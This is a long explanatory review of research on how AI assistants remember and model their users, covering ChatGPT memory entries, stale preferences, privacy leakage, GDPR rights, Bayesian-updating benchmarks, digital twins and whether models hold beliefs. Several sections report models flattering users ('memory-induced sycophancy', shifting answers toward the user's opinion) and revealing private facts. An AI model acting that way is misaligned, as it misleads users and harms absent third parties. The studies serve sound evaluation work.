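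ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory features. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, 65 of whom had at least one entry. Under OpenAI's documentation, as the paper reports it, ChatGPT may, without being asked, save details that could be useful later, but it should not save sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user requests it. Users can review, change and delete saved memories.

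Only 4 per cent of the entries followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses a looser search that covers English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allows for typing errors.

About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 per cent contained especially sensitive kinds. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35 per cent of the participants. About half of the entries (52 per cent) described something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 74 per cent of the time on the legal categories. But the sensitive entries are hard to reconcile with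 the stated policy unless the people they describe asked ChatGPT to store them.

Dash and colleagues judged that 84 per cent of the entries came directly from what the user had said. Even these entries can be out of date, apply to somebody else or be unwelcome in an answer.

### Stale and retracted preferences

An assistant with an outdated memory can keep helping with interests the user no longer has. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on PersonaMem-v3, agents brought up cruise planning or Spanish practice after the user's interest had ended. GPT-5.5 relied on an expired preference in 26 per cent of cases with a written memory and 51 per cent with Mem0, which retrieves short dated facts. A retrieved fact can match the topic and still be months out of date. Agents that searched the history themselves relied on expired preferences in 37 to 40 per cent of cases.

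The right response depends on how the preference is changing. Of 1,554 interests the researchers followed over 30 days, 77 per cent kept recurring, 13 per cent faded and 8 per cent grew. A system that discarded everything after a week would lose mostly good information. Expiry dates work better for preferences with an obvious end, such as those about a trip.

HabitusMem handled retracted preferences worse than replaced ones. Lu and colleagues wrote ten short histories in which a user retracts a preference and ten in which the user replaces one. The agents answered nine of the ten replacement cases correctly, but the Qwen agent got only one retraction case right and the DeepSeek agent two. The writer had marked the retraction in all ten memories, so the agents had the instruction but usually did not follow it. A safer design would remove a retracted preference before the agent sees the memory,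 although the agent might then infer it again from other evidence.

### A gift mistaken for the buyer's taste

Suppose Ana buys jasmine tea for her sister's birthday. If the assistant records the tea as Ana's own preference, Ana will start to see jasmine tea in her shopping suggestions. In Jiang and colleagues' results on PersonaMem-v2, models handled users' own preferences correctly 42.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's.

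Lu and colleagues tested the same confusion with a gift of jasmine tea and similar cases. Their agents gave the expected answer in at most one of ten cases, but the test is flawed because each user had already said they liked the item themselves, so recommending it to them was reasonable. Every memory had correctly recorded the purchase as a gift.

A separate stakeholder model would give the assistant a place to record this information. The purchase is good evidence about what Ana thinks her sister likes, weaker evidence about what her sister does like, and almost none about Ana's own taste. A system with only a user model has to record it under Ana or discard it.

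### Answers with too much of the user in them

An over-personalised answer uses a true fact about someone where it doesn't belong. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) distinguish three symptoms: including irrelevant personal details, putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, and repeating the same few preferences. They tested six language models with four kinds of memory on 1,700 questions. Adding memory lowered scores by 26 to 61 per cent.

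Part of that drop comes from the comparison itself, since a model with no memory cannot mention irrelevant memories. The results for factual accuracy are more worrying. When users' questions contained false statements related to their interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 for resisting them without memory and 38.6 when it retrieved passages from past conversations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this over-reliance on what a user has said before "memory-induced sycophancy".

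Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. Memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering the memories afterwards helped only a little and often made useful personalisation worse.

Choosing memories based on the request may work better. On PersonaMem-v2's general-knowledge questions, including the full history lowered the Qwen agent's score from 64.4 per cent with no memory to 51.9. With HabitusMem, it scored 64.9.

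The effect also depends on which model reads the memory. On PersonaMem-v3, a written memory raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for restraint from 57.0 to 69.9 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4 to 71.0. A developer who tests a memory system with one model therefore can't assume that it will have the same effect with another.

### Private facts nobody stated

People can reveal private facts without stating them. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. To build PersonaMem-v3, researchers used a language model to infer "covert concerns", such as health anxiety or financial stress, from the hashtags on posts that people had viewed or liked. They required repeated evidence for each inference, but the data included no self-descriptions to check the inferences against.

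Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate the way ChatGPT extracts memories. Their analysis suggested that saving a memory from every message would reveal even more sensitive information. They also trained models to reword a user's question before it is sent, so that it reveals less but keeps its purpose. By their measure, more than 94 per cent of the reworded questions prevented the sensitive inference.

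An AI system can protect private information by storing less of it or by controlling what reaches its answers. In a PersonaMem-v3 test, users going through events such as a divorce or an illness asked about something unrelated. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6 per cent of its answers when it had the full history and in 6.5 per cent when it had a written memory. The written memory may still have contained the sensitive facts, so the model could have used them in ways its answers did not show.

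### Access, correction and deletion

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a guess about Ana as well as something she said. Its definition of profiling covers automated processing that evaluates or predicts someone's preferences, interests, health or behaviour, which fairly describes a stakeholder model. Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects has extra protection, and an organisation generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process it.

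Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their data, and Dash and colleagues' volunteers used it to obtain their ChatGPT histories. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal ground for processing it. Ana's sister has these rights too, but she may not know that Ana's assistant has a record about her.

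Written records make access fairly easy because people can read them. A user model held in a network's internal activity would be much harder to show to anyone. Correcting a record is more difficult in a system like HabitusMem, which writes each memory from the raw history. If Ana edited a record, the next request could bring back the old version unless the system also saved her correction as a new observation.

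Deleting a preference is different from marking it "retracted". In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to forget that they prefer modernist to colonial architecture. The writer's training examples for such requests name only the topic, but the memory it produced also restated the preference and marked it as retracted. This helped the agent avoid answers that mentioned modernism, but the system still held the information the user had asked it to forget, both in the record and in the original messages. To erase it, the operator would have to delete those messages and any memories the writer had based on them.

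## Measuring how well language models learn about people

An assistant's stored record about Ana can be wrong even if it is readable and well organised. To check it, researchers have to compare what the assistant expects Ana to do with what she does. They don't need access to the assistant's memory or internal activity to make this comparison, so they can use it on any language model.

### Judging a model by its predictions

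The basic test is whether the assistant can predict held-out choices, meaning choices it had not seen when it formed its beliefs. HyperTrace's accuracy on users' choices between replies is one example. Such a score means little without a baseline and an upper limit for comparison. If four in five passengers take the slow train, an assistant that predicts the slow train for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about any particular passenger. And if Ana takes the fast train with probability 0.881, an assistant that knew her preferences perfectly would still be wrong on about 12 per cent of days.

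Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an assistant's confidence is justified. Suppose a person takes the fast train on about 88% of days, and two assistants predict it every day, one with a probability of 0.88 and the other with 0.99. They have the same accuracy, but only the first is calibrated.

Researchers can also test whether predictions improve as evidence accumulates. An assistant that scores 60 per cent on the first day and still scores 60 per cent after twenty choices has a good prior but is not learning. To judge how much it should have learned, researchers can compare it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that sees the same evidence. For this comparison, they must know every preference a person might have and exactly how people choose, so they usually have to simulate the people.

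### Five rounds of choosing flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game for this purpose. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The simulated user then reveals which flight they wanted. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, on which random guessing would score 33 per cent.

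The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 users after excluding the one with no preferences.

The ideal reasoner, which the researchers call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. For example, one set of flights in the paper has a ten-hour flight for $100, a seven-hour flight for $370 and a four-hour flight for $750. If the user takes the seven-hour flight, the assistant rules out users who care only about price or only about duration. The assistant then recommends whichever flight has the highest average value for the users who remain.

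| Assistant | Correct after one round (%) | Correct after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Five of the eight language models gained three points or less from four more rounds of evidence. Llama 3 70B was the exception, but it only reached the score that the Bayesian Assistant had after one round. Telling the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five.

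### Why educated guesses teach better than right answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate recorded conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the models imitated an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, they imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. These are the scores after the last round, in per cent:

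| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Right answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Right answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Right answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

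A teacher that is often wrong does better than the oracle, which is never wrong, because the oracle uses information that the student doesn't have. In the first round, the oracle recommends the right flight before the user has revealed anything, so nothing in the conversation could have led the student to that answer.

The same problem continues in later rounds. Suppose the evidence so far leaves a 50 per cent chance that the user wants flight 1, 30 per cent for flight 2 and 20 per cent for flight 3. Over many conversations like this, the oracle recommends flight 1 only half the time, while a teacher who always makes the most probable guess recommends it every time. A student with unlimited examples could average out the oracle's answers and learn that flight 1 is the most probable choice. With 6,240 conversations, most of them about different flights, the student benefits if every example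 shows the choice best supported by the evidence. The researchers similarly hypothesise that imitating the best guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and keep updating its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, have since looked for those beliefs inside the trained model.

The models trained only on flights, so their scores on hotels and shopping measure how far the skill transfers. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. The shopping task uses real products with written descriptions. It has no exact Bayesian teacher, because nobody could list all the preferences a shopper might have. Training directly on shopping conversations worked even better than training on flights, but a developer may not have any shopping conversations to use.

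Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. Every assistant did worse with them than with the simulated users, because people did not always choose what they had said they wanted. The untrained models did surprisingly well after one round, then failed to improve. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that such models often fall back on simple assumptions. One is that everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good guess for many real customers.

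With these human users, the models trained on Bayesian guesses beat the Bayesian Assistant. A likely reason is that the Bayesian Assistant doesn't account for careless choices, while the trained models only approximate its rule.

### How the models of 2026 do

All these models are now old, and newer ones have faced harder tests, several based on real people. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Forty-two people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Given a person's whole log, the best model correctly predicted 55.0 per cent of the answers, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four options. When the models were also given a profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, the best score was 73.2 per cent.

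About half the events in each log were synthetic, and the researchers had planted clues to the survey answers among them, so models would probably do worse with an unedited log. Models also can't achieve a perfect score, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Even so, the models inferred much less about a person from a month of logged events than they needed to answer the questions.

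Models can predict narrower decisions fairly well from a few earlier choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71 per cent from the instructions. It needed only two earlier choices to match its accuracy with the instructions, and the other eleven added about three points. The model may have stopped learning, or people's choices between lotteries may be too erratic to predict much better.

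Ellis and Huang's participants had to describe their own preferences, unlike the players in Lin and colleagues' game. When an AI wrote the instructions instead of the participants, the instructions worked about as well as the choices. Participants also did no better than chance at picking which of the two agents would represent them more accurately.

Predicting which reply a person would like best is harder. In *AttuneBench* (2026), the best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, ordered 64.6 per cent of pairs of replies correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced rankings that were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with people's.

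Reasoning modes seem to improve how models update their beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on simulated scientific experiments for which the exact Bayesian answer is known. Without reasoning, their beliefs were far from that answer after a few experiments, and the probability they gave to the true hypothesis was more than 30 percentage points too low. Reasoning greatly reduced the error in all three models tested with it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. Instructions alone are less effective. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models still departed from Bayes' rule when told to follow it.

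### Updating too far, and taking the user's side

The flight task scores only recommendations, so it can't distinguish a model that learns too slowly from one that jumps to conclusions. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured the size of each update in seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts each next flip. For someone who starts with no idea of the bias, the ideal probability of heads is:

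(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, this is 16/22 = 0.73. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their predictions were often too extreme, close to 0 or 1. An assistant that made the same error as the larger models would become nearly certain about Ana after a few trips.

Another task gave the models a user's ratings of 50 films, with the titles hidden, and descriptions of four types of viewer. The models had to work out the user's type and predict the rating of another film. The researchers measured how much probability would have to move to turn a model's answer into an ideal reasoner's. For the type of viewer, this fell from 61 per cent with the smallest Llama model to 45 per cent with the largest, but for the predicted rating it rose from 28 to 53 per cent. Some gap was inevitable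 because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the ideal reasoner had the full distributions. That doesn't explain why the largest model was closer to the ideal than the smallest on viewer type but further from it on ratings.

The researchers also used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, the model read the facts in stages. In the other, a simulated user told it the same facts in conversation, and the model replied as an adviser. In conversation, the models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault. The larger models corrected much of this difference as they received more evidence, while the smaller ones tended to keep favoring the user.

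Conversation biased the models towards the user more than it reduced their general accuracy. Their final verdicts became less accurate when the user was at fault and more accurate when the user was not, so for most models the average error hardly changed. The models' own replies may be part of the cause, because a model that has told the user not to feel guilty has that reassurance in its context when it next judges the case.

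With a stakeholder model, the person who isn't in the conversation loses out. If Ana tells her assistant about a quarrel with Ben, the assistant may form a less favourable belief about Ben than if it had read the same facts. It could then use that belief in its next decision about their shared kitchen.

### Flattery as a departure from Bayes' rule

A user's opinion may be evidence, so agreeing with it is not always flattery. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, but it is hard to decide how much agreement is excessive. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) judge this without needing to know the right answer. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome is true, and the probability of that evidence if it is false. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior that these probabilities imply.

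Suppose Ana wonders whether Ben would enjoy a camping holiday. The assistant starts at 0.5. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Ben would have kept his old tent if he likes camping and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. Ben has kept the tent, so the posterior should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.15) = 0.67. The researchers ask for the posterior in three ways:

| What the assistant reads | Its stated probability | Log odds | Distance from 0.67 |
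|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence alone | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| The evidence, and "Sarah believes he would" | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| The evidence, and "I believe he would" | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.18 |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which makes shifts near 0 or 1 comparable with shifts near 0.5. Sarah's opinion moves the assistant's log odds by 0.25, and replacing Sarah with Ana moves them by a further 0.64. The further shift measures sycophancy, because only the person holding the opinion has changed.

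Atwell and colleagues tested language models on predictions about conversations, moral judgements and judgements of what a culture accepts. Every model shifted its answers further when an opinion was the user's than when it was someone else's. The extra shift was 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.62 for the 3B version, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 in total when given the user's opinion, so comparing only its answers with and without that opinion would have overstated its sycophancy about fivefold.

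Sycophancy sometimes reduces the distance from Bayes' rule. If the assistant had been too cautious and stated 0.55 from the evidence alone, Ana's opinion might have moved its estimate to 0.65, which is almost right but for a bad reason. The researchers found that sycophancy usually increased the error of models that were already updating too far and reduced the error of those that were not updating far enough.

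They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. This much reduced the model's bias toward the user, with the extra shift for the user falling from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66.

The comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally well informed. That was reasonable in these experiments, where the third party was identified only by a common first name and the user claimed no special knowledge. The comparison would be unfair to Ana, who lives with Ben and knows far more about his holidays than Sarah does. To test a household assistant, a developer would need a third party who knows Ben as well as Ana does.

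### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

A model can infer a person's preferences or traits accurately and still not use them in its answers. Qiu and colleagues had their models rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. The calculated recommendations were generally better than the models' direct recommendations. In a medical task, Samanta and colleagues found that larger models could identify whether a patient tended to exaggerate or play down symptoms. Several models judged urgency better when the researchers added the model's own conclusion about the patient to the question.

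*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measures how much models lose by not acting on what they have learned about an opponent. In one of its games, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as choosing A 70 per cent of the time. The researchers used probes to extract each model's estimate of that strategy and calculated the best reply to it. In about 95 per cent of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34 per cent of the way from random to optimal play, although the best reply to its extracted estimate would have been nearly optimal. The same pattern appeared with the estimates that models stated in words, so it does not depend on the probes.

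The updating also got worse as the games went on. The researchers correlated each change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule required. For the internal estimates, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by turn 3 of a poker game and a word game. Early updates in the A-or-B game were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The larger models did the opposite with coins, so a developer can't correct for both by making every update a fixed amount larger or smaller.

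These were open models of at most 70 billion parameters. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, included three much newer ones. In their scheduling task, five people share their calendars, and then two of them learn that an appointment they had expected to move is now fixed. Only some of the others hear about it. The model reads everything and has to say what each person believes about the calendars, and then plan five meetings as that person would. In a second task, agents fetch objects around a house. All figures are percentages:

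| Model | Scheduling: beliefs correct | Scheduling: best plan given those beliefs | Household: tasks completed | Household: completed when told the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 81.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.2 | 88.7 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.2 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 20.0 |

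Claude Opus 5.5 identified everyone's beliefs correctly but found the best plan only about two thirds of the time. When the researchers supplied the beliefs in words, its score rose only to 77 per cent, so most of its difficulty was in planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such gap between identifying beliefs and planning. In the household task, each success is worth 2.5 points, so the three newest models are effectively tied. Qwen3.5-27B clearly did better when it was given the others' beliefs. The smaller Qwen model answered every fixed question correctly when given the beliefs but still failed most of the tasks.

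The gap also appears in other tests, and its size varies between models. *DialToM* (2026) found it in all 14 models tested, and it was smallest in Gemini 3 Pro. In *EnactToM* (2026), several models did much better on questions about beliefs than on tasks that required using those beliefs.

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether telling a model to consider another agent's beliefs changes how it behaves. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. Only one agent knows which, and it must either help or mislead the other through its movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. A competitor that ignores the other's beliefs should walk straight to the reward and reveal where it is, while one that considers them should feint towards the empty box. Telling the models to reason one way or the other did not reliably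 produce this difference. Most could not give coherent signals, and when one did, its partner failed to follow them.

A hybrid system with a separate module for beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the game was playable. But the other models had at most 15 billion parameters, and no people played for comparison. The study also didn't separately check whether each model had inferred its partner's beliefs correctly, so it is weaker evidence of a gap than the scheduling task.

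### Simulating a whole person

The most ambitious stakeholder models try to answer any question as a particular person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues built such simulations of about 1,000 people from interviews. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked each person the same questions again two weeks later and divided the simulation's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeated. If a simulation predicts 66.4 per cent of Ana's answers and Ana repeats 80 per cent of them, the simulation's normalised accuracy is 0.664 / 0.80 = 0.83.

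*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a project that used interviews to simulate people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the simulations' average normalised accuracy to 0.86. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached 0.74, so most of the score did not depend on the interview. In economic games, where people had to act rather than give opinions, normalised accuracy was 0.66.

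Researchers now call these simulations digital twins. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who completed hundreds of questions and tests, had a normalised accuracy of 0.88. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that little of such a score may be due to what is specific to the individual. On new questions, twins with a person's full data scored 0.748, twins with only demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The full data improved the correlation between twins' and people's answers, but it remained modest. The twins' answers also varied less from person to person than real answers did.

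A simulation can match a group's overall preferences exactly without any information about which members prefer what. Suppose 60 of 100 passengers prefer the slow train and 40 the fast one. A simulation that randomly assigns 60 passengers to the slow train and the rest to the fast one reproduces this split, but on average it is right about only 52 passengers (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). A simulation that assigns everyone to the slow train gets the split badly wrong but is right about 60 passengers. A company planning how many carriages to run should prefer the random simulation, but neither is much use to an assistant buying a ticket for a particular passenger.

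Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Almost everyone rates a free upgrade above a cancelled train, so predictions that follow this pattern will correlate well with people's answers across a long questionnaire. To test whether the twins distinguish one person from another, researchers have to compare people's answers to the same question. Combining many answers also makes a twin look more accurate, because errors cancel out. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), twins' answers to single personality questions correlated at 0.47 with people's real answers. For the five overall personality traits, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.82 after a correction for unreliable measurement.

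Developers also simulate users to train and test assistants, and in these simulations the user's manner matters as much as their opinions. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to read a conversation and describe the user in words. Another model then plays the user from that description, and a judge scores how closely the simulated user resembles the real one. During training, the judges also explained what each description had missed, which made the descriptions more specific. For example, UserRepGen-4B might write that a person reveals requirements one at a time instead of calling them "goal-oriented".

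On a scale from 1 to 10, simulations based on UserRepGen-4B's descriptions scored 4.95, compared with 3.90 for GPT-5.5's. However, each description in that test came from the conversation that the simulation had to reproduce. In another test, descriptions from a different conversation by the same user did only modestly better than descriptions of a random stranger, while a stranger's description did much better than none. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the simulation behave like a person in general.

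The descriptions contain some information about the individual. GPT-5.4 mini had to pick which of four conversations was by the same user as a fifth. It was right 44 per cent of the time using the full text and 51 per cent of the time using UserRepGen-4B's descriptions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Mehri and colleagues point out that this is also a privacy risk, because the descriptions could help somebody link a person's anonymous conversations.

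## Finding out whether a language model holds beliefs about its user

Researchers have to decide what counts as a belief about a user before they can find out whether a language model holds one. An assistant could book the right train for Ana every day without any internal state that represents her preferences, for example by booking the train most passengers take or by copying the last booking in its memory.

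### When a state counts as a belief

According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, an assistant believes Ana is in a hurry if assuming that it does lets us predict its bookings and its answers to questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this standard does not require consciousness, so even very simple systems may meet it.

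Other philosophers also want to know how the system produces its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both its internal representations and its dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concentrate on the representations. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets for money, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside the model. The paper proposes four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

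| Criterion | What it requires | Example for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Ana took the fast train" as true after she says so |
| Coherence | Related statements get compatible values | It does not also mark "Ana did not take the fast train" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | A probe for beliefs about trains also works for bread |
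| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Altering the representation changes the booking |

None of these is enough alone. Earlier researchers had trained a probe that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is too easy to satisfy, because labelling sentences by whether "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent as labelling them by whether "this is true". Use is difficult to check without knowing what the model is trying to do, since accurate beliefs about Ana would help a deceptive assistant as much as an honest one.

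Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because the underlying model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the task developers trained a model to do with the way the model does it. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who reproduced, but humans still came to track the truth about many things.

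Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that the earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and made no claim about what language models ultimately are. People learned to use the word for creatures that can find things out. If you ask someone whether a pot is full of water, they can go and look, then change their answer. A chatbot limited to text cannot do this, but Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. By that standard, an assistant that can phone a shop to check whether it is open is a better candidate for having beliefs than one that cannot check.

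*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the firmer position that any implicit beliefs these models have would be about statistical correlations between words, because developers train them to predict words from start to finish. On this view, a model could have beliefs about which words tend to follow Ana's, but none about Ana. In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar argue that current systems lack the rational responses to evidence that genuine thinking requires.

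Researchers can test whether attributing a belief to a model makes its behaviour predictable, whether the model uses that belief, and whether evidence changes it appropriately. They have no comparable test for conscious belief, and a state could pass all three tests whether or not the system experiences anything.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on interpretationism. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely the outcome was and 13 that required a decision.

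If a model has a belief about the case, a single number between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. Suppose an assistant believes with probability 0.25 that Ana is in a hurry. We offer it a bet that gains four points if she is and loses one point if she isn't. This bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.20, so the assistant should accept. If the bet gains only two points, the threshold rises to 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.33, so it should decline. To allow for inconsistent answers, the researchers used a rule of this form:

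log odds of accepting = β × (log odds of the belief − log odds of the threshold)

This is the noisy-choice rule with log odds in place of utilities. If β is 4, the assistant accepts the four-point bet with probability 0.76 and the two-point bet with probability 0.16. Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions had an AUC above 0.90. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", so guessing would score 0.5. On a similar measure that also covers numerical answers, predictions for capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which supports the idea that the answers depend on a single degree of belief.

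The rule also worked for the best models on domains and question types that the researchers had not used to fit it. This matters because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any set of answers after the fact. Weaker models were more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision not described as a bet.

For the best models, asking for a probability provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A developer may therefore be able to measure many beliefs by asking. But the cases were all about patients, players and experiments, and models may be less likely to state their beliefs about the person they are talking to, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with race.

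For an interpretationist, the result is good evidence of belief. But a spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would do even better on the kidney cases, so anyone who thinks a spreadsheet has no beliefs will want evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Looking for the belief inside a flight recommender

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. They compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses and the other on the right answers, and set four requirements:

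| Requirement | Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the recommendations that Bayes' rule implies | Share that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represents the right beliefs | Divergence from the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acts on those beliefs | Accuracy after researchers insert a new belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
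| Turns beliefs into choices correctly | Accuracy gained by calculating the choice from the model's beliefs | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The model trained on Bayesian guesses made fairly sensible mistakes. When it got a recommendation wrong, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the Assistant's last choice 17 per cent. The model trained on right answers gave them 48 and 26 per cent.

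Gemma 2 9B processes text through a stack of 42 layers, and the researchers trained probes on each one to find the beliefs. The user's likely preferences became readable in the middle layers, from about the 15th to the 25th. The probes found almost nothing in the original model, which had no training on flights.

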